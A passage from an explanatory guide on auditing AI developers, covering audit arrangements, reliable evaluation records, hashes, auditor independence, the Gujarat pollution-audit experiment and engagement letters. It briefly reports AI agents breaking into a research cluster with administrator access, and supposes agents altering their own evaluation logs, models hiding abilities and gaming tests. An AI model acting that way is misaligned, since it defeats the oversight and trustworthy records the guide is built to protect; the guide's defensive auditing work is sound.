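A company can employ its internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without sending it outside the company, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their colleagues. Engineers who move into internal audit also need a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm can start quickly and appears more independent, but it knows less about how the company works, needs access to the company's secrets, and may also be selling it consultancy.

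Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement for frontier developers, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The executive can keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company and give the specialists only what they need, which protects secrets but gives up some assurance. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence directly. A company's audit arrangement can also change as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

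Internal audits usually cover high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three years. The paper puts the gap between major frontier model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. Quarterly audits would be more up to date, but each takes weeks of interviews and document requests, often involving the same safety staff. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident. A company can also order a rapid review when an unexpected problem arises, but the review typically takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

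Continuous auditing is more promising for a company that changes its system as often as the invented one does. Software could compare the time of every sign-off with the time of the release and send the internal auditor any sign-off that came after it. This suits controls that leave a precise electronic trace, but the software can't judge whether the reviewer was right to approve the change. Someone also has to audit the software, since a report of no deviations could mean that the script is broken.

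Professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to the information they need. Frontier developers have a reason to hesitate to give it, because someone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could do great harm with them. The paper sorts information into four kinds, and a company that withholds one of them limits what the internal auditor can conclude.

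| Information | Examples | What the auditor can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is responsible for what |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Logs, test results, system settings, model weights | Whether automated controls work, and how the model behaves |

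Operational information is the easiest to underrate. Boeing had documented procedures for making its 737 MAX aircraft, but audits found that staff had not followed them. Sharing technical information carries the greatest security risk. Developers can reduce it with secure rooms, different levels of access for different auditors, and short, monitored sessions. If developers withhold technical evidence that the audit needs, Gomez and colleagues recommend that the internal auditor give only limited assurance and explain why.

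The paper's recommendations draw on auditing standards and experience in other industries, not on trials at AI developers. They are a sensible starting point, but nobody yet knows which arrangement finds the most problems at a frontier developer.

### A review before the audit

A pre-audit review is a small rehearsal that lets the company find gaps while it still has time to fix them. The internal auditor can run it. If the company doesn't have one, anyone who understands the controls but doesn't operate them can run it instead.

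The reviewer first lists every audit criterion and, beside each one, the control that should meet it, the person who operates that control, and the record it produces. Suppose a company has promised a customer that people can always reach a human agent. If the only entry beside that promise is "staff rota", the company has a plan for meeting it but can't tell whether anyone answered the phones. A control that matches no criterion may still be useful, but the company should ask why it exists.

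Next, the reviewer tests a few cases of each important control, choosing difficult ones such as a midnight fix, a change made while the usual checker was on holiday, or an update to the supplier's model. Fifteen cases are enough to expose a common problem but not to rule one out.

The reviewer then records each gap, separating faults in design from faults in operation because they need different repairs. The invented company's log might look like this:

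| Gap | Fault in | Repair | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter changes bypass the change log | Design | The settings page requires an approved log entry | Release manager | Attempt an unlogged change, then check the next 20 filter changes |
| 3 of 15 sign-offs came after release | Operation | The release software refuses unsigned changes | Head of engineering | Attempt an unsigned release |
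| An engineer who left in May can still release changes | Operation | IT removes the access; personnel staff report departures the same day | IT manager | Compare the access list with the next month's departures |
| No policy requires a rollback drill | Design | The policy requires two drills a year | Head of customer service | Hold a drill with the night-shift manager in charge |

Each repair needs one owner and a date. Someone other than the owner should do the retest, using changes made after the repair. If the gap turns up again, the company probably fixed the individual case but not its cause. For example, late sign-offs tend to return about a month after staff are reminded to sign on time.

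The review has to come early because fixing a control doesn't erase earlier deviations. If the company's SOC 2 period starts in January 2027 and sign-offs are late until March, the accountant will still find the late ones from January and February. Staff must not backdate missing approvals, because that would turn a control failure into falsified evidence. They can add a note that explains what happened and carries the date it was written.

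### When an outside auditor can rely on internal audit

An outside auditor can save time by using some of the internal auditor's work, but remains responsible for the conclusion. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the outside auditor must first consider whether the internal auditors are objective and competent, whether they work systematically and check the quality of their work, and whether the specific work is adequate for the engagement. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* adds that neither competence nor objectivity makes up for a lack of the other. It also calls for auditors to do more of the work themselves as the risk associated with a control rises.

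An outside auditor can most readily rely on internal audit work when it consists of routine tests with clear answers. If the invented company's internal auditor has compared all 1,200 sign-off times with the release times, the outside auditor could check the script, repeat the comparison for one month against the original records, and then rely on the internal auditor's results for the rest. The internal auditor has to keep the script, the data and a list of the exceptions, because the outside auditor can't repeat the test from a summary that reads "no issues found".

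The outside auditor should do the work directly where it depends heavily on judgement or where a mistake would be serious. Examples include assessing whether the 500 refund questions are a fair test and whether a frontier developer had good grounds for releasing a model that came close to a danger threshold. An internal auditor may hold an honest view on either question, but readers of the audit report expect a view from someone independent of the organisation.

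Some internal audit work is unsuitable for an external auditor to rely on, however careful it is. An internal auditor who reports to the head of product, or who designed the release gate, isn't objective about releases. Objectivity is also a problem if a company outsources its internal audit to a firm and then hires that firm as its external auditor, because the firm would be relying on its own work.

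## Records that let an auditor trace a decision

An outside auditor often arrives months after the decisions being audited. By then the invented company's assistant has changed hundreds of times, and the reviewer who approved a particular release may have left. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's evidence standard for auditors of US listed companies, says that asking staff isn't enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. The auditor needs records that trace a decision back to the evidence behind it.

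### A document request

An auditor can send the following request before the first interview. A company can use it earlier to find out what it lacks.

| Stage | Documents to request | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risk assessment | Intended and forbidden uses; dated risk assessments; risks accepted, and by whom | Did the assessment come before launch, and does it cover today's uses? |
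| Data sources and rights | List of sources with their origin and licence or other legal basis; labelling instructions and checks; privacy assessments | May the company use the data, and is the data good enough? |
| Training and version history | Every version of the model, instructions, documents, tools and filters; training records or the supplier's version notices | Which system were customers using on a given date? |
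| Evaluations | Test plans, run records, raw answers and scoring code, including failed and abandoned runs | Do the raw results support the reported scores? |
| Release decision | Approvals, refusals and exceptions, with the evidence the approver had and any objections | Who decided, when, and what did they know? |
| Operation | Access lists, alerts, human reviewers' decisions, complaints, a sample of conversations | Did the controls keep working after release? |
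| Incidents | Times of the event, detection and notification; cause, repair and retest | How fast was the response, and did the repair work? |
| Retirement | Date and reason; notices to customers; lists of what the company deleted and kept | Can anyone still use the old version, and can the company still explain its decisions? |

The auditor should first ask for complete lists of changes, test runs and incidents, then choose which cases to examine, because a company that chooses the examples will pick ones that make it look good. Original files are better than screenshots, which usually leave out details such as who last edited an entry.

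The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has its own request list, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index*. The ICO (2023) released it in reply to a freedom-of-information request, but withheld the files of completed audits because companies had supplied the information in confidence. The index has more than 90 items, with space beside them for the name and reference of each document supplied. Many items are ordinary, such as organisation charts and firewall rules. Others are specific to AI, including checks on data labelling, tests of human review, and plans and results for tests of accuracy and bias. An auditor who has both the plan and the results can see whether the company dropped a measure that gave poor results.

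The ICO also asks for evidence of "trade off decisions", such as accepting a less accurate system to collect less personal data. Companies often make these decisions in meetings and never write down the reasons.

ICO audits typically last no more than a week, so ICO staff read the documents beforehand to decide where to look. The ICO's audit toolkit links each control to a risk and to suggested evidence. The ICO expects a log of each release and treats "overly-frequent updates/releases" as a possible sign of weak internal checks. The invented company makes 23 changes a week, so it should expect auditors to ask about this and have its sign-offs ready. The ICO's list is for data-protection audits, so it has no item for raw test logs or for retiring a model. An auditor with broader criteria has to add these.

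The EU's AI Act will make a similar list compulsory for providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out nine headings, which include:

- the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones
- how the provider built the system, with the reasons for its main design choices and the origin of its data
- the system's limits, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight
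- why the chosen performance measures are appropriate
- changes made over the system's life
- the plan for monitoring it after sale

The provider must also keep "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". This wording helps an auditor because a summary of the scores doesn't satisfy it. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to prepare the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

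High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough, because many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system over who does what. For example, a log might record that the assistant passed a complaint to staff at 17:58, but not whether anyone took it up. The invented company's assistant isn't high-risk, but the company should still record both the handover and whether someone took up the complaint.

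### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document describing a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card covers the model and the safeguards around it, and frontier developers usually publish one with a major release. Both help an auditor decide what to test. But the developer chooses which results to include, so the auditor has to trace any important figure to the underlying records.

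The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a model's documentation covers its limits, risks and intended uses, and that the developer has documented what changed since the previous version. For the invented company, the supplier's model card may be the only detailed account of the underlying model. The company should save a dated copy for each version it uses, because the supplier may later revise or remove the card.

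### What makes a record reliable

Drug regulators have long experience of unreliable test records. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), calls for data that is attributable, legible, recorded at the time, original or a true copy, and accurate. It doesn't apply to AI companies, but most of it carries over. A reliable record of an AI test or decision is:

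- **Made at the time and dated.** A reviewer who fills in a month's sign-offs on the last Friday is relying on memory. A time stamp from the software is better than a typed date.
- **Attributable.** If five engineers share one login, the log can't identify which of them approved a release.
- **Complete.** It includes failed tests, refused releases and abandoned runs.
- **Protected from change.** Only authorised people can correct it, and the original entry stays visible.
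- **Linked to an exact version.** The FDA points out that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". A score of 98% is little better without the version that earned it.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists failures that the FDA had found at drug companies since 2014. Some companies switched off the software that recorded changes, discarded results, or had people sign for reviews they hadn't done. Others repeated a test until it gave the desired result, a practice called "testing into compliance".

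An AI company can easily rerun a test until it passes, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If an assistant's true error rate on refund questions is 3% and its mistakes vary randomly between runs, five attempts raise its chance of passing the 500-question test from about 11% to about 45%. An auditor who sees only the passing run would have no reason to suspect a problem.

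Companies sometimes have good reasons to exclude a result. The FDA requires drug makers to document a scientific justification, and the people deciding whether to release a drug still receive the original data. Similarly, if a server fault cuts off 40 of the assistant's answers, the company can repeat those questions but should keep the 40 cut-off answers and an explanation of the fault.

Missing records are harder to find than false ones because the auditor has to start from a source outside the log. *AS 1105* requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that make it so. It also treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than the company's own. The supplier's bills are one example of such evidence. If the company has records of 900 test runs but the supplier charged for about 1,400,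 the company should explain the difference.

### Hashes and append-only logs

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different code, and with a modern method nobody can practically create another file with the same code. Suppose the company calculates a hash of its test results on the day of the test and sends the hash to the auditor. A year later, the auditor can recalculate the hash from the company's copy. If the two codes match, the file hasn't changed.

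Hashes can also show whether two tests used the same material. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a tool for tests in which one language model grades another's answers. The tool hashes the prompts and the selection of test items, so a researcher can tell whether a difference between two scores might come from a difference between the tests.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the original results were honest. It also gives little protection if the person who edits the file can replace the stored hash, so the company should send a copy of the hash outside the company.

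An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. To correct a mistake, staff add a second entry that refers to the first. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes entry 40, it no longer matches the hash in entry 41. The hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged, and someone could still delete the most recent entries unnoticed. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider makes such a deletion detectable.

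### Evaluation records that an outsider can repeat

Even a genuine test log may leave out details that an outsider needs to repeat the test. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The main guides largely agree on what to record, however. For one run of the refund test, the record might contain:

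| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Assistant version 947 and the exact version of the supplier's model |
| Prompts | Full text of the assistant's instructions and all 500 questions |
| Settings | Temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and the limit on answer length |
| Tools and documents | Order search switched on; refund terms dated 1 October |
| Scoring | Correct answers and version of the scoring code; if another model grades the answers, its version and prompt |
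| Runs | One started, one finished, one reported |
| Exclusions | None; otherwise, each excluded answer and the reason |
| Uncertainty | 8 wrong out of 500, or 1.6%; 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 3.1% |
| Tester | The release manager, using the same connection as customers |

The confidence interval is the range of error rates reasonably consistent with the result. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) recommends one for almost every evaluation, because readers want to know how the system would do on similar questions as well as on the ones in the test. Here the assistant passed, but the top of the range is above the company's 2% limit, so its true error rate might still be too high.

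The tester's identity matters because a developer has more reason than an outsider to want a good score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results, with a field for whether the developer or a third party ran the test.

Testers often adjust prompts or scoring rules after seeing early results, which can be legitimate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without this record, a reader can't tell whether the testers fixed a faulty question or removed a hard one.

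Software can enforce much of this record-keeping. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends that a run fail automatically if required fields are missing, if the scoring code has no version, or if the model's label could later refer to a different model. It also distinguishes a basic run record from a "replay bundle", which adds the outputs, a copy of the software environment and other details needed to attempt an exact repeat. The invented company could keep the basic record and the answers for every test, and keep the full bundle only for tests that support public claims.

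Even with a complete record, nobody can rerun a test if the model is gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the fifteen models named in a study of how language models describe the structure of prompts and found that ten were no longer available. But the study's stored data was still useful. When the researchers audited seven of their own claims and assumptions, only one was still strongly supported, and they found every failure without collecting new data.

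An auditor can check a retired model's score by grading its saved answers again. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models read Indian prescriptions, stores the version of the scoring rules with each result and never combines results from different versions. Grading one batch a second time gave exactly the same scores. Rerunning a language model is less exact, so an auditor who does so should expect a similar score, not identical answers.

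### Tracing one claim to the raw log

Suppose the invented company's website has carried this statement since 20 October 2026: "In our latest test, our assistant answered 98.4% of refund questions correctly." The auditor follows it back through five records:

| Record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Website | The statement and its publication date |
| Approval of the statement | The head of customer service approved it on 19 October, citing test run 731 |
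| Change log | Run 731 tested version 947, which got 8 of 500 answers wrong; the reviewer approved it at 16:05 on 15 October, and it went live at 16:40 |
| Run record | The test started at 14:10 that day on version 947 and the exact model version then in use, with one run and no exclusions |
| Raw test log | 500 questions, answers and scores, with a hash that matches the one sent to the auditor on 15 October |

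The auditor counts 492 correct answers out of 500 in the raw log, or 98.4%. The auditor then compares the eight wrong answers and a sample of the correct ones with the refund terms in force that day, and checks the supplier's bills for unrecorded runs. If the auditor finds no problems, the evidence supports the figure for version 947.

The words "latest test" in the statement soon become inaccurate, because by early December the company has made about 170 more changes and tested many of them. The company should either include the test's date in the statement or update the statement.

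Suppose the run record gives the supplier's model as "latest" instead of an exact version number, and the supplier switched that label to a new model on the afternoon of 15 October. The hash still matches and the auditor still counts 492 correct answers. But the auditor can't tell whether the old model or the new one produced them, so nobody can connect the score to the system customers used after 16:40.

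Running the test again in December wouldn't help, because it would measure December's model. The supplier may have a record of when it switched the label, and the auditor should ask for it. If the supplier has no such record, the auditor can report only that some version of the assistant scored 98.4%. The company could have avoided the problem by setting its test software to reject "latest" as a version number.

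### Keeping records out of the system's reach

An AI system that can take actions might change the records of its own behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent with that much access could change a score or delete a log entry. Companies must therefore keep a system's evaluation and decision records where that system can't access them.

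Ordinary security standards already contain the measures needed to protect audit records. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* reproduces a NIST control for keeping audit records on a different system from the one under audit, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't automatically control the other. Open Security Architecture lists two related controls, which protect the records with write-once storage and cryptography.

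Storing the log separately does not help if its entries are false, so the software around the agent should record what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's own report. At the invented company, that software could have permission to add log entries but not to change them. The assistant would have no access to the log, and the engineers whose releases are in it would have read-only access.

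### How long to keep records, and what to delete

A company should keep its records at least until the auditor has finished and someone has checked the fixes, and longer where a law, a contract or a lawsuit requires it. It should also keep old versions of its public promises, because an auditor may need to know what customers were told on a particular day. The ICO looks for a dated log of past privacy notices for this reason.

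Test records take up little storage. If the company runs the refund test 900 times a year, it produces 450,000 answers, or about one gigabyte at two kilobytes each. If the questions use invented customers, they contain no personal data.

In real conversations, customers mention their addresses, illnesses and debts. If the company keeps every conversation for ten years, a thief could steal them all, and lawyers could demand them in a dispute. Staff would also have far more to search whenever an auditor or a customer asked for something. For most purposes, the company can keep a small sample with names and addresses removed, plus the conversations connected with complaints and incidents, and delete the rest on a fixed schedule. The ICO's list includes both the schedule and a log of what the company destroyed, so an auditor can tell routine deletion from an attempt to hide something.

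If a customer has a legal right to have a conversation erased, the company can't comply when the text is in an append-only log, which nobody can edit. It should keep the text in a separate store and put only a reference number in the log. Staff can then delete the text and add a log entry with the date and reason, without changing earlier entries.

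## Choosing the auditor and agreeing the scope

Good records are of little use if the auditor has a reason not to examine them closely. In most AI audits, the organisation being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and negotiates the scope. The organisation can therefore weaken the audit before the work begins, sometimes unintentionally.

### Threats to independence

| Threat | How it can distort the audit | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
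|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the auditee | The auditor fears a dispute over the fee if the findings are bad | A fixed fee, due whatever the result, or payment by someone else | Extra work on a problem eats into a fixed fee; a shared fund needs someone to run it |
| Hope of repeat work | The auditor softens this year's report to win next year's contract | A limit on the share of revenue from one client; a contract for several years | Small firms may not find enough other clients; a poor auditor is harder to replace |
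| Auditing one's own advice | A firm that designed the release process is unlikely to call it badly designed | No consultancy for audit clients | The company has to hire two firms |
| Job moves | The auditor hopes for a job at the auditee, or used to work there | A waiting period in both directions | Fewer experts are available |
| Shared investors | A bad report would cost the auditor's owners or staff money | A ban on shares for the lead auditor; disclosure by everyone else | Some experts can't sell their shares |
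| Control over publication | The company publishes good results and buries bad ones | A right to publish, agreed before the work starts | Some companies will refuse the audit or give less access |

Illinois will require that an auditor's fee not depend on the result, but an auditor could still favour a client in the hope of repeat work. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. That limit is hard to meet in frontier AI. A firm that earned equal fees from all six signatories of the White House accord, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

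An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access to each new model. Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, so an outside evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model.

In such a small field, a long waiting period can rule out too many people. In that case, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employee do a narrow technical job on the audit but not lead it. Many AI experts also hold shares in frontier developers, and former employees can't easily sell theirs while the company is private.

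A newer worry is who invests in the audit firm. If one private-equity fund owns part of both the auditor and the auditee, a bad report hurts the fund. Cohn (2026), in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*, reported in August that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants was considering how private equity affects its independence rules.

A more thorough remedy is for someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund, because many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic has also backed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Insurers could pay too, since they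 lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they have little reason to fund checks on harms that nobody can claim for.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these models, because there is little evidence on how well each works. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, but the accord's signatories are due to hire their own auditors by then.

### The Gujarat experiment

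The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator.

Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

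Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
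- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

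Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, which provided a check on the honesty of the ordinary audits. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

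Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

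The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every plant under the new rules got that change at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

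### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

The old Gujarat system already had certificates, rotation and penalties for false reports, but these measures failed while plants chose and paid their auditors. This is a serious warning for AI, because the new laws and the accord also leave developers to hire their own auditors.

The warning is easier to apply to AI auditing than the remedy. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. Someone could also regrade an AI system's saved answers, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a safety officer has real authority. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check quality by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, but a frontier developer would then have to show its secrets to another firm.

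Random assignment also needs a good supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms were working in the first year. With only a handful of AI auditors, some of them with conflicts, a random draw would have few eligible candidates. The chosen auditor would also need months to learn how the developer works, and Duflo and colleagues accept that complex audits may call for assignments longer than a year.

Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. The accord has no penalties, so a more honest audit might change nothing unless the findings became public or a customer cared about them.

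Private companies can still borrow parts of the design. Suppose a large customer wants an audit of the invented company's refund advice. The company could name three auditors it would accept and let the customer choose, with the fee fixed in advance. After the auditor has graded 500 answers, a second tester could regrade a random 100 of them. The regrading would take a day or two, and the auditor would know from the start that some of the grades would be checked.

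### Who is qualified

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. This is partly true, because the people who can test a frontier model and the people who can audit a company mostly work for different organisations.

Technical evaluators such as METR know how to find out what a model can do and how it might cheat on a test. But few such organisations exist, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist workforce is probably a few hundred people. Some of these specialists may never have had to check whether a change log is complete or whether someone backdated an approval.

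Accountancy and certification firms routinely do that kind of checking and have rules on independence and evidence. But an accountant might accept a refund test because staff ran it on schedule, without noticing that the questions were too easy.

Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argued in November 2026 that AI audits need both audit and technical expertise, because neither alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, and independent reviews of audit quality. Strict rules on who may audit would benefit Schellman and A-LIGN, the audit firm whose vice-president, Patrick Sullivan, wrote the Federal News Network commentary. Desai's case for mixed expertise is more persuasive than the case for accreditation, because it would require firms like Schellman to share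 work with technical specialists or hire more of them.

Technical specialists have their own interests too. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and of AIUC. They also favour mixed teams, in which a lead auditor brings in specialists but takes responsibility for the whole audit.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's September analysis describes proposals that don't rely on a market of competing auditors. One would create a single independent testing body. Others would have a government body approve AI systems before release, or place outsiders inside AI companies. A single body would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. Outsiders working inside a company would see a great deal, but they might become too close to their colleagues to judge the company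 impartially. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes a similar trade-off between access and credibility across hundreds of assessment methods.

Auditors also need to know about the product's users. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes an expert who says the same product needs a very different assessment if the company markets it to children. For the invented company's assistant, a former complaints manager might spot bad advice that an engineer or an accountant would miss.

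Mixed teams are probably the best choice for now, as long as the lead auditor checks how the parts of the audit fit together. For example, if the evaluators test version 947 of the assistant while the accountants examine approvals, the lead auditor has to confirm that the reviewer approved version 947.

A company can compare bidders by giving each the same flawed test record, such as one that gives the version of the supplier's model only as "latest". A good bidder will ask which version that was. The company should also ask each bidder who will do the work, how much of the bidder's revenue comes from its largest client, and whether it can show a past report with unfavourable findings.

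A very low bid deserves suspicion, as it did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a frontier audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. An audit of the invented company would cost far less, but the organisation can still check a bid against the hours the work needs. If each of 60 sampled changes takes half an hour to examine, the sample alone needs 30 hours, so a bidder who offers to finish the whole audit in two days isn't planning to examine the full sample.

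### The engagement letter

The engagement letter is the contract between the auditor and the auditee. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate these contracts privately, so outsiders can't tell what an evaluator gave up to get access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed baseline terms, called AEF-1, on matters such as conflicts of interest and limits on publication.

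The invented company's letter might contain these terms:

| Term | What the letter says |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The release policy in force on each date, and at most 10 wrong answers to 500 refund questions that the auditor chooses |
| Systems and versions | The assistant on the website and in the app; every version live during the period for approvals, and the version live on a day the auditor picks for the refund test |
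| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Exclusions | The training of the supplier's model, because the company has no access to it; the report states this beside the conclusion |
| Access | All change and test records, the settings pages, a test copy of the assistant, and interviews with staff the auditor selects; the report lists any refusal |
| Right to publish | The auditor may publish the scope, conclusion and limitations whatever the result; the company may remove personal data and trade secrets but can't change the conclusion |
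| Disputes | The company has ten working days to correct facts in the draft; its objections go in an annex; an agreed arbitrator settles disputes over access or redactions |
| Fees | A fixed fee, half on signing and half on delivery, plus a daily rate for extra work, up to a limit |

The letter should also let the auditor expand the audit when something looks wrong. If the auditor finds three late approvals in one team, a fixed sample of 60 changes may no longer be enough. Without a budget for extra work, the auditor must either investigate at a loss or leave the problem alone.

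The auditor should write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them afterwards. The company should promise not to adjust the assistant to the auditor's questions. If the company publishes its own summary of the report, the auditor should confirm that the summary is fair.

A company that dislikes the draft report could also suppress it by dismissing the auditor and hiring a more agreeable one. The letter can discourage this by making the full fee due even if the contract ends early, and by letting the auditor tell the customer that the engagement ended before the report was complete. A new auditor should ask whether there was an earlier one and get permission to speak to them.

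### How a clean report can mislead

Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's 1,200 changes last year went through its release software. Staff made the other 200 on a settings page, where they edit the assistant's instructions and filters. The engagement letter covers "changes made through the release software". The auditor samples 60 of those, finds a timely sign-off for every one and issues a clean report.

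The report is accurate, but nobody reviewed 150 of the changes made on the settings page, which were one in eight of all the changes that year. One of those 150 gave the assistant the wrong refund deadline. The company may not have planned this. Its IT manager might have suggested the scope because the release software produces a tidy list.

A scope can be too narrow in other ways:

| Scope | True finding | What a customer might wrongly believe |
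|---|---|---|
| January to March | The company handled every incident on time | It handled the incident in May on time |
| Conversations in English | The assistant got 8 of 500 refund questions wrong | Its advice is as good in Spanish |
| The written policy on human agents | The policy meets the agreed criteria | Customers can reach a human agent |

According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The required audit doesn't cover age, so an employer can comply and publish good results for a tool that unfairly rejects older applicants.

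Some exclusions are sensible, because an audit of everything would cost too much, but the reader needs to know how much each one leaves out. A customer can work out what to ask next from "We did not examine 200 of the 1,200 changes, including every change to the assistant's filters", but might dismiss "We did not examine the settings page" as minor. To give those figures, the auditor has to count all the changes before agreeing to look at only some of them. If the gap would defeat the customer's purpose for the audit, the auditor should insist on a wider scope or turn down the work.

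The engagement letter should let the auditor publicly correct the company if it misstates what the audit confirmed, for example by advertising that "independent auditors confirmed we review every change".

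## Giving the auditor access to models, staff and confidential material

The auditor and the organisation should agree on access separately for each claim the auditor has to check, because a phrase like "all relevant access" in an engagement letter can leave them arguing about what it includes. To check an assistant's refund advice, the auditor needs little more than the assistant itself. To find out whether a frontier model hides its abilities, the auditor may have to look inside it, and the developer will worry about theft.

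### Kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sends inputs and sees the answers | How the system handles the questions asked | Failures that nobody thought to provoke, and the reasons for the failures found |
| Queries with logs and reasoning traces | Also sees records of real use and the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether a right answer came from sound reasoning; what goes wrong with real users | Anything the model doesn't write down |
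| Model internals and fine-tuning | Reads the weights and the values the model computes while answering; can train it further | Abilities that ordinary tests don't bring out; how the model behaves once someone strips its safeguards | Whether staff follow procedures |
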